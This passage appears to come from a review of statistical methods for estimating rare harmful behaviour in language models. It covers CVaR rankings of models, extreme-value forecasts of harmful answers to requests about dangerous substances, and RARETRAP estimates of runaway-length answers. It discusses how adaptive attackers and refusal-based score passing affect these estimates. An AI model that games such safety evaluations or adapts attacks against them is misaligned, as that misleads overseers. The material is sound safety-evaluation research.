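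### CVaR on socially sensitive prompts

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, compared 11 models by CVaR. Each model answered 901 socially sensitive prompts once, and three judge models scored the answers for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. The researchers converted these to four harm scores h_i between 0 and 1 and combined them:

H = 1 − Π (1 − h_i), L = −log(1 − H)

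The main measure is the average of L over the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts. It ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B.

Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide large differences in the tail, but their results show little sign of this. Ranking the models by average L gives the same order as ranking them by CVaR, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Gemini has an average of 0.46 and a CVaR of 3.50, while Claude has 0.45 and 3.78. When they resampled the prompts, they could separate 80% of model pairs, and the uncertain pairs were mostly models ranked close together, like these two. CVaR would add more if some models resembled A and others B.

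The logarithm also affects the size of the tail, because raising H from 0.90 to 0.99 adds as much to L as raising it from 0 to 0.90. That would make sense if H were a calibrated probability of harm, but Abhishek and colleagues say it is not.

The researchers propose rejecting any model whose CVaR exceeds a chosen limit, however good its average. With a limit of 4, five of the 11 models would pass. Since the scores have no absolute meaning, the data don't show whether 4 is a safe limit. A model could also pass by refusing to answer, so the researchers caution that a low score doesn't mean an answer is both safe and useful.

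A tester could use the same approach for rewording by scoring the severity of each change between wordings and comparing the CVaR of those scores with a baseline CVaR for repeats of the same wording. The difference between the two CVaRs is useful, but it isn't the CVaR of the wording effect, because the worst 5% may contain different cases in each.

### Forecasting from a test to deployment

A deployed model may receive millions of times more requests than any test contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small values, to predict what happens at a larger scale. They first estimated p, the probability of the harmful behaviour, for each request in a test set. Then they forecast three quantities for a larger set:

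- the highest p of any request
- the share of requests for which p exceeds a threshold
- the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every request once

The last of these can be high even when no single request has a high p.

The forecast converts p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). If 1/n is the share of requests that score at least ψ, then for the highest scores

log(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

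The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n. If the most dangerous 1 in 100 requests have a p of at least 0.001 and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least 0.01, the line predicts 0.046 for 1 in 10,000 and 0.13 for 1 in 100,000. A small error in the test can cause a large error in the forecast. If the second estimate had been 0.02 instead of 0.01, the last forecast would have been 0.29.

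Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be much lower than the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates instead.

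Angell and colleagues also made a simpler forecast, in which the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a p above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n, where F(τ) is the share of test prompts whose p is at most τ. If 1% of test prompts exceed 0.5, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will. Using 30% of their 7,725 rewrites as the test set, they accurately predicted the results for the other 70%.

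However, they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request had rewrites in both sets. This tests whether the method can predict new wordings of familiar requests, not new requests. Because the method doesn't fit a curve, it also can't predict a p higher than any in the test set. Both forecasting methods assume that new prompts resemble those in the test, but Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

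### Rare relative to which prompts?

The probability of a rare failure depends on how often each prompt occurs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit with RARETRAP, a method that generates prompts by a fixed random procedure based on a second model's vocabulary and estimates how often they trigger extremely long or repetitive answers. The prompts are strings of 40 tokens, not rewordings of a question. Most of the tested models decoded greedily, so differences between their answers came from the prompts.

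RARETRAP estimates the probability of rare events in steps. With one set of prompts for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the longest tenth of answers had at least 637 tokens. RARETRAP then generated variations of the prompts behind those answers and kept only the variations whose answers also reached 637 tokens. The longest tenth of these new answers had at least 1,267 tokens. After another round, 93% of the answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.93%.

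RARETRAP requires no access to weights or probabilities, unlike importance sampling with an altered model. Eshra and colleagues could therefore test Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using 3,700 prompts, they estimated a 0.023% chance that an answer would run to at least 6,000 tokens. A direct count over the same number of prompts would be expected to find about one such answer. RARETRAP's estimates agreed with direct counts in the four settings where they compared them, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

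When Eshra and colleagues based the prompts on Nemotron's own vocabulary instead, Nemotron's probability of giving a 20,000-token answer rose from 0.93% to 54.5%. Across their tests, using a different source of prompts changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100. They therefore present the results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

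Grok-3 wrote all 25 rewrites in response to one instruction, so Angell and colleagues' results describe only those rewrites. Dangerous wordings could be much more or less common in real users' requests. With a log of real requests, a tester could weight each type of wording by how often people use it. Attackers choose their wordings deliberately, so their success rate needs a separate estimate.
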